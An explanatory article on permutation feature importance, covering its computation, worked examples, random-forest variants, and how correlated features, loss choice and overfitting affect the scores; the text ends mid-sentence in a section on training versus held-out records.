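# Permutation feature importance: measuring a model's reliance on its inputs, and how correlated inputs mislead it

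## What is permutation importance for, and what must one know to follow it?

Permutation feature importance, or permutation importance, measures how much a trained model's accuracy depends on one of its inputs. The analyst shuffles that input's values across the records of a dataset, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. The more they worsen, the more the model relied on that input for its accuracy.

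A model might estimate the price of a home from its floor area, number of rooms and district, with an average error of 20,000 euros. If we shuffle the floor areas among the homes, each home keeps its own number of rooms and district but gets another home's floor area. The model is unchanged, but it now works from wrong areas, and its average error might rise to 60,000 euros. Shuffling the districts instead might raise it only to 25,000. In this invented example, the model's accuracy depends far more on floor area than on district.

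Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, mention that permutation importance can help analysts find the inputs that must be measured with high precision, make a "black box" model more transparent, and work out when a model may fail. Their case study examines COMPAS, a commercial model for predicting whether an offender will reoffend, because of concern that such models rely on race or sex. Companies also have a financial reason to use permutation importance, since they pay to collect and store inputs that may not improve the model's predictions.

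### The terms

A model here is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. Training fits the rule to examples with known outcomes. Permutation importance is applied after training, when the rule no longer changes. Each example is a record (one home, one row of the table), and each input is a feature (one column). Statisticians often call a feature a variable, covariate or predictor.

Loss measures how wrong one prediction is. For prices, it might be the squared difference between the estimate and the sale price. For a yes-or-no outcome, it might be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's error is its average loss over many records.

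That average depends on which records go into it. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training records, and its error on them is then far lower than its error on new homes. Analysts therefore hold some records back from training. The error on these validation records, the validation error, estimates how well the model predicts for homes outside the training data. Most of what follows concerns changes in the validation error.

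Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together along a straight line, as floor area and number of rooms do. Dependence is broader, because two features are dependent whenever knowing one helps in guessing the other, whatever the shape of the relation. If the smallest and largest homes in a town were near the centre and the mid-sized ones further out, floor area and distance from the centre could have a correlation of zero, yet knowing one would still help in guessing the other. Much of the literature uses "correlated" where "dependent" would be more exact.

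Most of the later argument depends on two terms, which floor area and number of rooms can also illustrate. The marginal distribution of the number of rooms is its spread over all homes, whatever their size, from those with one room to the occasional villa with ten. The conditional distribution of the number of rooms, given a floor area of 40 square metres, is its spread among homes of that size only, almost all of which have one or two rooms. Shuffling assigns room counts from the marginal distribution, regardless of each home's floor area.

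Readers can try this on *Apartments Data*, a dataset that comes with DALEX, a software package for explaining models. It lists the surface area, number of rooms, district, floor, construction year and price per square metre of 1,000 artificial apartments. As in real life, the number of rooms is correlated with the surface area.

### What sort of answer the score gives

Permutation importance is a global measure because it gives each feature one number for a whole dataset. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the model predicted a certain price for one house.

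A feature can matter to a model across a whole dataset yet make almost no difference to a particular prediction. *Explaining Models and Predictions*, a textbook chapter on the modelling software tidymodels, gives an example using a linear model, in essence a weighted sum of the features, of house prices in Ames, Iowa. Shuffling the neighbourhood column hurt the model's accuracy considerably. But in its prediction for one older duplex in the North Ames neighbourhood, neighbourhood accounted for a shift of only 0.001 on the model's logarithmic price scale, compared with −0.082 for floor area.

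Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner point out in *Introduction to Feature Importance* that a single global score per feature can also hide differences between subgroups, so a feature that is decisive for city flats and useless for farmhouses would get a middling score.

The Ames example also shows that a score describes only one model. In the random forest, which predicted prices more accurately, neighbourhood was the second least important of the six features. Both models also had latitude and longitude, so the forest may have been getting location from the coordinates. Neither score shows how much neighbourhood actually matters to house prices in Ames. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a Python machine-learning library, warns that a feature of low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one.

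Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy, and a feature can change the model's predictions without improving them. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 features and an outcome, all random and independent of one another, and trained a tree-based model on too few records. The model fitted chance patterns and used a number of the features in its predictions. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features, showed this use. Permutation importance on new records rated all 20 features as irrelevant, which was also correct, because none of them helped the model predict the outcome.

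The score also doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect on the prediction. A high score for floor area could mean that the model predicts higher prices for larger homes or lower ones. Analysts use other tools to find the direction, such as plots of the average prediction against the feature's value.

In practice, the most harmful mistake is to confuse what a model relies on with what causes the outcome. Lemay and Bastin (2026), in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*, faced this problem with data on 652,781 flights at a major international airport. A flight number's past punctuality is correlated with delay but doesn't cause it, so giving the flight a new number wouldn't reduce its delay. A forecasting model can still make good use of such a proxy, and shuffling it would then rightly raise the error. Lemay and Bastin therefore trained separate models, allowing proxies in those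 that forecast delays and excluding them from those meant to trace where delays come from. The importance method is the same in both cases, but the features have to be chosen carefully for each purpose. Fisher and colleagues chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" partly to keep the focus on prediction.

### From random forests to any model

In the late 1990s, researchers were already adding noise to the inputs of neural networks to find out which ones mattered. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the shuffling version in *Random Forests* (2001), the same paper that introduced random forest models.

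A decision tree predicts through a series of questions about the features, such as whether a home's floor area is above 80 square metres or whether it is in the old town. A single tree is easy to follow but often inaccurate. A random forest combines many trees that differ by chance. Each tree is trained on records drawn at random from the original data, with each record put back after it is drawn. Each question in a tree can use only one of a few features picked at random for that question. The forest averages the trees' predictions or, for categories, takes a majority vote.

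Because each record is put back after it is drawn, some records appear several times in a tree's training set and others not at all. With n records and n draws, the chance that a given record is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for large n. So each tree leaves out roughly a third of the records. These out-of-bag records can serve as that tree's validation set, without any data having to be set aside.

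Breiman called a forest of a thousand trees "impenetrable". A doctor with an accurate forest still could not tell which measurements made it accurate. To find out, Breiman took each tree's out-of-bag records, shuffled one feature's values among them, ran them down the tree and recorded its votes. He measured the feature's importance as the percentage increase in the forest's error rate. This required only one run of the forest and no separate test set.

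One of Breiman's demonstrations used the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error, which gave that issue a high importance score. Breiman then trained a forest on that issue alone, and it predicted party about as well as a forest trained on all 16, with an error rate of 4.3 percent.

The other demonstration, on a diabetes dataset with eight features, had a less tidy result. The second feature stood out as the most important when shuffled, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. A forest using only the second feature had an error of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent using all eight. Adding the eighth feature lowered the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding the sixth instead lowered it to 26.4 percent, even though the sixth had a lower importance score. Breiman attributed this to the eighth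 feature carrying some of the same information as the second, so that a forest that already has the second gains little from it.

Breiman's procedure works tree by tree, so it applies only to models built from trees. Fisher and colleagues removed that restriction by shuffling the inputs of the model as a whole. They treat the model as given and compare its expected loss with and without a feature shuffled. The model can be anything that takes inputs and returns predictions, such as a neural network, a regression formula or a flowchart used in an emergency room.

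### Why it spread

The most direct way to measure how much a feature contributes to a model's performance is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. eli5's *Permutation Importance*, the documentation of another Python package, gives the standard objection that retraining the model for every feature can take a lot of computing. Shuffling a feature's values requires only new predictions from the existing model.

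It also helped that permutation importance assumes nothing about a model's structure, so it can compare a forest with a neural network. *Variable's Importance*, a chapter from a book on explaining models, describes this as perhaps the method's greatest merit. Tree-based models have their own importance measures, which add up how much each feature improves the splits in the trees. But according to scikit-learn's manual, these measures favour features with many distinct values and can rate a feature highly even if it is no use on new data. Neural networks have no comparable built-in measure. Permutation importance is also easy to use, since scikit-learn can compute the scores with a single function call.

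Permutation importance is still routine in 2026. *A systematic evaluation of machine learning classifiers for event-by-event background rejection* (2026) compares ways of filtering unwanted events out of PET scanner data. It applies permutation importance to all its models because the neural networks have no built-in measure of importance. In astronomy, *VAR-PZnn* (2026) uses the method to rank the inputs of a neural network that estimates the redshifts of active galaxies.

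The largest application among recent papers is at Pinterest, where hundreds of models pick and rank content, each using tens to thousands of features. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recomputes importance scores every day for the models in live use. Retraining a model typically takes days, so the system can't retrain once per feature. Even shuffling used to be too slow because each feature needed a separate job, so the engineers made the model and data load once for all the shuffles. On three million records, each additional feature now takes 41 seconds instead of 45 minutes.

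Pinterest uses the scores only to shortlist features it might drop. For a search model with 111 features, Arun and colleagues used shuffling, and a variant that blanks a feature out, to assemble nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 candidates. Removing any of the three sets still looked harmless after retraining. In a live test with users, removing the largest set worsened one of the secondary measures, and Pinterest removed the set of 48. On a separate ranking model, dropping eight features cut the number of trainable parameters by 29.9 percent, with no statistically significant loss of user engagement over three weeks.

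Permutation importance can mislead when features are correlated, which Arun and colleagues call the main statistical limitation of ordinary shuffling. When floor area is shuffled, the number of rooms still supplies part of the same information, so both features can score too low. Shuffling also creates homes unlike any in the training data, such as a 35-square-metre flat with nine rooms. Scores for correlated features can therefore be either too low or too high.

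## How is the score computed?

To compute permutation importance, we need a trained model, a loss and a set of records with known outcomes, usually the validation records. The procedure is:

1. Let the model predict the outcome of every record, and average the losses. This is the baseline error.
2. Shuffle one feature's column among the records. Leave the other features and the outcomes in place.
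3. Let the same model predict again from the shuffled records, and average the losses.
4. Subtract the baseline error from the new error, or divide the new error by the baseline error.
5. Put the column back in its original order.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh shuffles, and average the results.
7. Move on to the next feature.

Step 5 is easy to forget in hand-written code. If we shuffle the number of rooms while the floor areas are still out of order, the new error reflects the loss of both features.

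The scikit-learn manual describes the same steps but uses a performance score, such as accuracy, instead of the error. Because a higher score is better, the order of subtraction is reversed, and the importance is the baseline score minus the average shuffled score. In both versions, a positive importance means that shuffling made the predictions worse.

### An example by hand

Suppose a model predicts 2a + b, and we have four records with features a and b and outcome y. The loss is the squared error.

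| Record | a | b | y | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled a | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean | | | | | 0.5 | | | 9.5 |

The baseline error is 0.5 and the error after shuffling a is 9.5, so this shuffle gives a an importance of 9.0.

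We then restore feature a to its original order and shuffle feature b, whose original values are (0, 1, 1, 2). Shuffling b three times gives a different result each time.

| Shuffled b | Predictions | Squared errors | Error | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 1) | 3, 6, 6, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4, 4, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2, 6, 7, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

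The model uses b in every prediction, but the first shuffle gives b an importance of zero because it removes the errors on records 2 and 4 and adds equally large ones on records 1 and 3. The last shuffle swaps the b values of records 2 and 4, which happens to correct both of the model's mistakes, so the importance is negative. The average over the three shuffles is 0.33. No shuffle of b can give an importance above +1.5 or below −0.5, so these three already span the whole range.

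### Difference or ratio

Fisher and colleagues define the score without reference to any particular shuffle. Call the feature of interest x, all the other features together z, the model f and the loss L. Now draw two records, A and B, independently from the population. The two errors are:

- E₀, the expected value of L(y, f(x, z)) when y, x and z all come from record B;
- E₁, the expected value of the same loss when x comes from record A, and y and z come from record B.

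In E₁, the feature keeps its marginal distribution but carries no information about the outcome. The importance is then either of these:

- difference = E₁ − E₀
- ratio = E₁ / E₀

Fisher and colleagues use the name "model reliance" mainly for the ratio. A ratio of 1 means shuffling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. The single shuffle of a in the example gives a ratio of 9.5 / 0.5 = 19.

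The choice between the difference and the ratio can't change the ranking of features within one model and one dataset, because they all share the same baseline. It matters when we compare models or problems. If we express house prices in thousands of euros instead of euros, every squared-error difference shrinks by a factor of a million, while the ratios stay the same. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio for this reason.

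The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline error is small. Suppose the outcomes of records 2 and 4 were 5.1 and 9.9, so the model missed each by 0.1 instead of 1. The same shuffle of a would then give a difference of 9.9, close to the earlier 9.0, but the ratio would rise from 19 to 1,981. The ratio is undefined for a model with no errors. The difference also has simpler statistical properties, and an analyst who wants it free of units can divide it by the variance of the outcome.

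A common compromise is to divide the difference by the baseline error, which gives the ratio minus 1. Breiman's percentage increase in error is this number times 100. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, used this relative score for neural networks that correct German wind-gust forecasts for up to 21 hours ahead. Forecast error varies with lead time, so plain differences would have mixed a feature's importance with the difficulty of forecasting that far ahead.

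### Every pair of records instead of one shuffle

A single shuffle gives each record one replacement value out of many possible ones. Fisher and colleagues remove this element of chance by trying them all. With n records, their estimate of E₁ is

E₁ ≈ 1 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of L(yⱼ, f(xᵢ, zⱼ)) over all pairs of different records i and j.

In the example, record 1 keeps b = 0 and y = 2 and takes a from the other three records in turn. The predictions are 4, 6 and 8, with squared errors of 4, 16 and 36. Records 2, 3 and 4 contribute three errors each in the same way. The twelve errors add up to 134 and average 11.17. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 gives an importance of about 10.67 for a. For b, the twelve errors add up to 14 and average 1.17, so its importance is about 0.67.

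The sum leaves out the four pairings of a record with its own value. These are the original records, whose errors make up E₀, so including them would pull the importance towards zero, from 10.67 to 8 for a and from 0.67 to 0.5 for b. Without them the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples.

Ordinary shuffling has this small bias because, on average, a random shuffle leaves one record with its own value. Fisher and colleagues show that every pairing occurs equally often across all n! possible orders, including the pairing of each record with its own value. If we averaged the importance of b over all 24 orders of the four records, we would therefore get 0.5. The average difference from shuffling is (n − 1)/n times the all-pairs difference. Shuffling therefore understates the difference by a quarter with four records, but by only a tenth of a percent with a thousand,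 which is too small to need correcting.

The all-pairs estimate requires many more predictions than shuffling. For each feature, one shuffle requires n predictions, while all pairs require n(n − 1). For 10,000 records and 100 features, five shuffles per feature take about 5 million predictions, and the all-pairs estimate takes about 10 billion.

Fisher and colleagues offer another unbiased estimator that needs only about n predictions. It splits the records into two halves, matches each record in the first half with one in the second, and swaps the feature's values within each pair, so every record gets another record's value. But it still uses a single arrangement, so the result depends on which records are matched. If we match record 1 with record 3 and record 2 with record 4, a gets an importance of 12.0, and b gets the values (1, 2, 0, 1), the same shuffle that gave it an importance of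 zero earlier.

For linear models with squared error, there is a shortcut to the exact all-pairs result, and its cost grows only in proportion to n. Rearranged for a single feature, the formula of Fisher and colleagues is

difference = 2 × β × Cov(x, y − the other features' contribution to the prediction),

where β is the feature's coefficient in the model and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. For a, the coefficient is 2 and the covariance between a and y − b is 2.67, so the difference is 2 × 2 × 2.67, or about 10.67, as before.

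### Choices that change the answer

The score depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the all-pairs importance of a is 16 times that of b. With absolute error, the importances are 2.5 and 0.33, so a is only 7.5 times as important. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, and scrambling a produces more of them than scrambling b does.

scikit-learn shows the effect on real data, with a linear model of how diabetes progresses in patients. By R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, the top features were a blood measurement called s5 (0.204), body mass index (0.176), blood pressure (0.088) and sex (0.056). By mean squared error, the same features scored about 1,014, 873, 439 and 277. These are the same results on another scale, because R² is just 1 minus the squared error divided by the outcome's variance. The mean absolute percentage error, which divides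 each error by the true value, is a different yardstick. It kept the order of the first three features, but sex no longer passed the manual's cut-off, which requires the average importance to be more than two standard deviations above zero.

According to the manual, results can differ much more between metrics when one class is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a model uses a single feature to flag 80 of them with no false alarms. After we shuffle that feature, the 80 flags fall on random payments and catch perhaps one fraud. Accuracy drops only from 99.8 to about 98.2 percent, but the share of frauds caught drops from 80 percent to about 1. An analyst who looked only at accuracy could think the model barely relies on the feature.

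The loss can score a predicted probability distribution as well as a single predicted number. For example, Schulz and Lerch used a loss that compares the observed wind gust speed with the whole distribution their networks predict. The best loss is normally the one that matters for the model's actual use.

**The number of repeats.** According to *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021), scikit-learn's function shuffles each feature five times by default. The diabetes example used 30 shuffles, and the scores from individual shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.050 for s5 and 0.048 for body mass index. An average of five shuffles would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, close to the gap of 0.028 between the two features, so chance could reverse their order. Averaging 30 shuffles reduces the standard deviation to about 0.009.

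Repeats matter less when there are many records, and at Pinterest's scale further shuffles add little. Arun and colleagues, the engineers there, note that R repeats divide the variance due to shuffling by R, but more records also reduce it. Each repeat runs the model on all the records again, and they argue that the same computing time could be used for more records instead.

Some columns belong together because they encode a single input. Many models can't take a category such as a home's district as an input, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which turns the district into several columns of zeros and ones, one per district. If the columns stand for the old town, the harbour and the hills, a home in the old town is (1, 0, 0). Shuffling only the harbour column can change that home to (1, 1, 0), which puts it in two districts at once, and can leave a harbour home in none. It also scores each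 column separately, and those scores don't add up to a score for the district.

Shuffling all the columns of the category in the same order fixes this, because each home then receives another home's complete district code. Shuffling the district before encoding it has the same effect. The definition by Fisher and colleagues allows columns to be shuffled together, since x can stand for several columns.

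Schulz and Lerch used a shared shuffle for a different reason, which was that scores for single columns would not have been comparable between their networks. They started with 20 weather forecasts for the same hour. Two networks received the mean and standard deviation of the 20 predicted gusts, and a third received all 20 values sorted by size. Schulz and Lerch therefore shuffled all the columns derived from the gust forecasts together. These forecasts were the most important source of information in all three networks.

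### Three versions for random forests

The steps above leave little room for interpretation for most models, but with random forests one can measure the error of the whole forest or of each tree, on either separate test records or out-of-bag records. Bénard and colleagues read the code of four packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions of "mean decrease accuracy".

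**Testing the whole forest on test data** is the general procedure applied to a forest, and scikit-learn offers only this version. When data are scarce, holding back test records makes the forest less accurate, so Bénard and colleagues recommend the out-of-bag versions instead.

Most software implements Breiman's approach by testing each tree on its out-of-bag records. The program shuffles the feature, computes the rise in each tree's error, and averages the rises over all trees. The R packages ranger and randomForest work this way.

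Another version measures the error of **the whole forest on out-of-bag records**. It also shuffles the feature separately for each tree, but for each record it averages the predictions of all the trees that did not train on that record into one forest prediction. It computes the error from these averaged predictions, before and after shuffling. The R package randomForestSRC offers this version.

The score depends on whether the trees' errors or their predictions are averaged. Take a record with a true value of 10 and two trees that did not train on it, both of which predict 10. After shuffling, one tree predicts 14 and the other 6. Each tree's squared error rises by 16, but the forest's error does not rise because its average prediction is still 10. The trees' errors can cancel like this because each tree receives a different replacement value for the record. In the test-data version, all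 trees receive the same replacement value, so their errors are less likely to cancel. With unlimited data, the version that uses the whole forest on out-of-bag records therefore converges to a different quantity from the test-data and tree-by-tree versions.

By default, randomForestSRC uses an intermediate method. It divides the forest into blocks of ten trees, scores each block as a small forest, and averages the scores. Blocks of one tree give the tree-by-tree version. Two analysts with the same data and similar forests can therefore get different scores, and even different rankings, because they use different packages.

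By default, the randomForest package divides each feature's average rise in error by the standard error of that average, which depends on how much the rise varies from tree to tree. Bénard and colleagues call this questionable because the variation is close to zero for a feature with no influence, and dividing by a tiny number can produce a high score. A feature with an average rise of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.0002 would score 5, while one with a rise of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.5 would score 4. The standard error also shrinks as the forest grows, so adding trees raises the scaled scores even if no feature has become more important. The ranger package can apply the same scaling but does not by default.

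## What does a rise, no change or a fall in validation error mean?

The shortcut formula for linear models also explains why a score is positive, zero or negative. Apart from a factor of 2, it multiplies the feature's coefficient, which describes how the model uses the feature, by a covariance. This covariance measures how the feature actually varies, in the validation records, with the part of the outcome that the other features don't account for. If the coefficient and covariance have the same sign, shuffling raises the error. If they have opposite signs, the error falls, and if either is zero, the error stays the same on average. The formula applies only to squared error and models that add up separate contributions from the features, but the same three results occur with any model.

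### When the error rises

A rise in validation error means the model used the feature and predicted better with each record's own value than with a value from another record. The rise is measured in the units of the loss, which can make its size hard to interpret.

*xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for feature importance, gives an example with 5,000 artificial records. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. Two more features, x₂ and x₄, play no part in it, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. A random forest trained on some of the records got these scores on the others, by squared error:

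| Feature | Effect on the outcome | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 6.67 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.82 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00002 |

x₁ has twice the effect of x₃ but almost four times the score, because squared error squares the effect. The small positive score of x₂ shows that the forest made some use of it, presumably as a stand-in for x₁.

The formula also shows why a score doesn't indicate whether the prediction rises or falls with the input. If the outcome were −2x₁ + x₃, an accurate linear model would give x₁ a coefficient of −2. The covariance would also change sign, so the product would stay positive. A positive score therefore means that the model has the direction right, whichever direction that is.

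Validation error can rise after shuffling even when the model would do better without the feature. Suppose the outcome is 0.1x, where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model predicts x, which exaggerates the effect tenfold. The mean squared error is 0.81 before shuffling and 1.01 after it, so the feature has a positive importance of 0.2. But a model that ignored x and always predicted 0 would have an error of only 0.01. Shuffling replaces the right values of x with wrong ones, and the model still gives them the same weight.

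A feature may also help a model only in combination with another. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two independent coin tosses, where the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but a model that has both can predict it perfectly.

This model's error, measured as the share of wrong answers, is 0. Shuffling the first coin makes half of the answers wrong, so its importance is 0.5. The second coin's importance is also 0.5. Shuffling both coins still raises the error only to 0.5, because shuffling one already reduces the model's accuracy to chance. The two scores add up to 1.0, twice the increase in error from shuffling both coins. Each score includes the whole interaction, because shuffling either coin destroys it.

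*Feature Importance*, a chapter from an early edition of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, notes that the scores add up approximately to the total drop in performance only if the features don't interact. Even then, the total is the drop from shuffling all the features, which is larger than the model's advantage over a model with no features. For example, if the outcome is x, with variance 1, and the model predicts x, the squared error is 0. Always predicting the average gives an error of 1, but shuffling x gives an error of 2 because the model then bases its predictions on wrong values. For an accurate linear model with independent features, the squared-error scores add up to twice the variance that the model explains.

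The diabetes model in scikit-learn's manual is linear, so it has no interactions. Even so, the scores of its top four features add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's R² of 0.356 on the validation records. The score of 0.204 for s5 therefore can't be its share of that R².

### When nothing changes

A score near zero is harder to interpret than a clearly positive one. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) warns that it does not prove the feature and the outcome are unrelated, since a poor model may have failed to capture the relation, or the loss may be insensitive to it.

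The simplest explanation for no change is that the model ignores the feature. A decision tree that never splits on a home's construction year makes the same predictions whatever the year, so every shuffle changes the error by exactly zero. We can check this by seeing whether any individual predictions change, as well as the average error. A zero from a single shuffle is not enough to show that the model ignores the feature, as the first shuffle of b in the hand-worked example showed.

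The model may have good reason to ignore a feature, because **another feature carries the same information**. In a second example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise. x₂ would predict the outcome well on its own, but it adds nothing once x₁ is known, so the best model leaves it out and it scores zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) states the general rule that if a feature adds nothing once the others are known, the best possible predictor doesn't depend on it and its score is zero. Real models often use both features to some degree, which the next section covers.

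**The metric may be too coarse.** Suppose that 6 of the 20 patients with a blood marker have a disease, as do 4 of the 80 without it. A model that uses only this marker correctly gives the first group a 30 percent probability of being ill and the second group 5 percent. Neither probability reaches 50 percent, so the model labels all 100 patients healthy and is wrong about the 10 who are ill, an error rate of 10 percent. Shuffling the marker changes none of these labels, so the error rate stays the same. By this metric the marker has no importance, although it separates a high-risk group from a low-risk one.

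A metric that uses the probabilities, such as the AUC (area under the curve), avoids this. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the model gives the ill patient the higher probability, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC is 0.72, and shuffling the marker lowers it to about 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, tested how much this matters. They simulated data with 15 features related to the outcome and 50 noise features, and varied the smaller class from half of the records to one percent. The usual score, which uses the error rate, became worse at separating the related features from the noise as the classes became more unequal. A score that used the AUC did better on unequal classes and about equally well on equal ones.

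The loss can miss a relation even when the outcome is a number. Rain might leave the average duration of a bus journey unchanged but make the duration much less predictable. With squared error, the best prediction is the average, so the best model ignores rain, and rain's importance is zero. Ewald and colleagues use a case like this to prove that zero importance does not imply independence, even for the best possible model under that loss. To detect the effect of rain, we would need a model that predicts the whole range of likely durations and a loss that scores that range.

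The last possibility is **a poor model**. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is x². The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear model does not use x, and the importance of x is zero. A model that squares x predicts perfectly, and shuffling x raises its error from 0 to 0.44. The scikit-learn manual warns about bad models for this reason and recommends checking a model's accuracy on held-out records before computing any scores.

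This matters even when a model misses only part of a relation. Dankers, in *PFI*, a chapter of an online book from LMU Munich, used four independent features with effects of 2, 3, 1 and 4 on the outcome. With a well-tuned gradient boosting model, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, the features ranked in the right order, with ratios of up to 2.4 on test records. When Dankers made the model too simple, the highest ratio fell to about 1.6, and the first feature dropped to last place, although its effect is twice that of the third. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of the same book, adds that an inaccurate model's scores can vary greatly from one run to the next.

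### When the error falls

A fall in validation error means the model predicted better with shuffled values than with the real ones. Often the fall is small and due to chance, like the −0.5 from one shuffle of b in the hand-worked example. Averaging over more shuffles reduces the randomness from shuffling, but it can't correct for an unusual validation set.

*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) used only 86 records. The analysis split them into five parts, tested a model on each part in turn and shuffled each feature 200 times per part. This gave 1,000 ratios per feature of the error after shuffling to the error before. Only one feature had at least 97.5 percent of its ratios above 1. For any other feature, a single shuffle on one part could have shown no rise, or a fall.

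Some analysts use falls in error to judge which rises are meaningful. *Predictive model of multiple emergency department visits among adults* treats the largest fall for any feature as the size of effect that noise can produce, and counts a feature as important only if its rise is larger. This assumes that chance produces rises and falls of about the same size, which isn't quite true in random forests. According to *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, the out-of-bag scores of features unrelated to the outcome are skewed towards positive values, so a noise feature can pass the threshold more easily than it should.

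*The revival of the Gini importance?* describes a version that addresses this by splitting the data in half, training a forest on each half and computing the importance on the other half. A later section covers formal tests of whether a score could be due to chance.

**Overfitting** can also lead to a fall, but indirectly. If a model has learned a chance pattern in a pure noise feature, the feature's covariance with the outcome is zero in the wider population, so its average score on new records is zero, however large its coefficient. But the coefficient multiplies any chance covariance in the validation records. The more the model relies on noise, the further the score can be from zero in either direction.

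The score is negative on average only if the model has the direction of the feature's effect wrong. This can happen if the effect is weak and there are few training records. Suppose the true effect is +0.1, but the model has learned −0.3 from an unlucky sample, and x again has a variance of 1. Shuffling x then reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.10.

**The relation may also have changed** between the training and validation records. For example, homes near a railway station might have sold for more in the years covered by the training data, but for less in the validation data because the line had switched to noisy freight trains. A model that correctly learned the old relation now predicts too high a price for these homes.

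In the extreme case, the model predicts x, but the outcome in the validation records is −x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1.

- Before shuffling, each prediction misses by 2x. The squared error is 4x², which averages 4.
- After shuffling, the prediction and the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

The importance is −2 as a difference and 0.5 as a ratio. The model's predictions depend only on this feature, but they are worse with its real values than they would be with random ones.

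To tell a changed relation from overfitting, we can train the model on only part of the training records and compute the score on the rest. The score should be positive if the relation was real when those records were collected, and around zero or negative if the model only fitted chance.

Fisher and colleagues show that a model with a ratio below 1 is usually not the best one available. The model in the example predicts b × x with b = 1 and has an error of 4. The best model of this form has b = −1 and no error. If we move b gradually from 1 to −1, the importance rises from −2 to +2, so it must pass through zero. It does so at b = 0, where the model ignores x and has an error of 1, which is lower than the error of the model we started with.

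In their general argument, they follow the same path from the bad model to the best one. They assume that the best model has a ratio above 1, that the ratio changes smoothly along the path, and that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out an increase in error partway. Linear models with squared error meet the last condition, but neural networks generally don't. Fisher and colleagues also note that a model with a ratio below 1 can still be fairly accurate if its other features predict well. Good overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses a feature the wrong way round.

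### Training records or held-out records?

The scores so far have come from records that the model had not seen. Scores from training records can be very different. For the early edition of the book, Molnar trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, on 200 records with 50 random features and a random outcome, so there was no real relationship to learn. The model's average absolute error was 0.29 on the training records and 0.82 on new ones, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean.

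On the training records, many of the 50 features looked important, and X42 had the highest ratio, 1.21. On new records, the ratios were close to 1, and X42 scored 1.04. Part of this contrast comes from using ratios, because the training error is smaller and the same increase in error therefore gives a larger ratio. Measured as differences in error, X42's scores are about 0.06 on the training records and 0.03 on new ones.

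Dankers found the same pattern with features that did matter. The well-tuned model had ratios between 1 and 2.4 on test records and between 1.1 and 4 on training records. Deliberately overfitting the model widened the range much further on the training records but hardly changed it on the test records. The order of the features stayed the same in both.

The order of the features also changed on real data. Dankers used 1,470 employee records from IBM to predict who would leave the company. In an overfitted model, distance from home was the most important feature on the test records but fourth on the training records, where overtime came first. In a model that was too simple, work-life balance was last on the test records and first on the training records. All the ratios in that model were between 0.9 and 1.2, so this reversal may mean very little.

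Permutation importance is a change in error, and errors on training records underestimate the error on new records. For this reason, mlr3's *Model Interpretation*, a chapter from a book on machine learning in R, recommends computing importance on an independent test set.

One argument for using training records is that the training score reflects what the model has learned to use, while the test score reflects whether using it helps. eli5's documentation makes the same distinction. Molnar plotted the support vector machine's average prediction against X42 and found that the model did depend on it, as the training score suggested. A practical argument is that analysts often want to train the final model on all their data, which leaves no records for testing. Cross-validation avoids this by training several models on parts of the data, but the scores then belong to those models and not to the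 final one.

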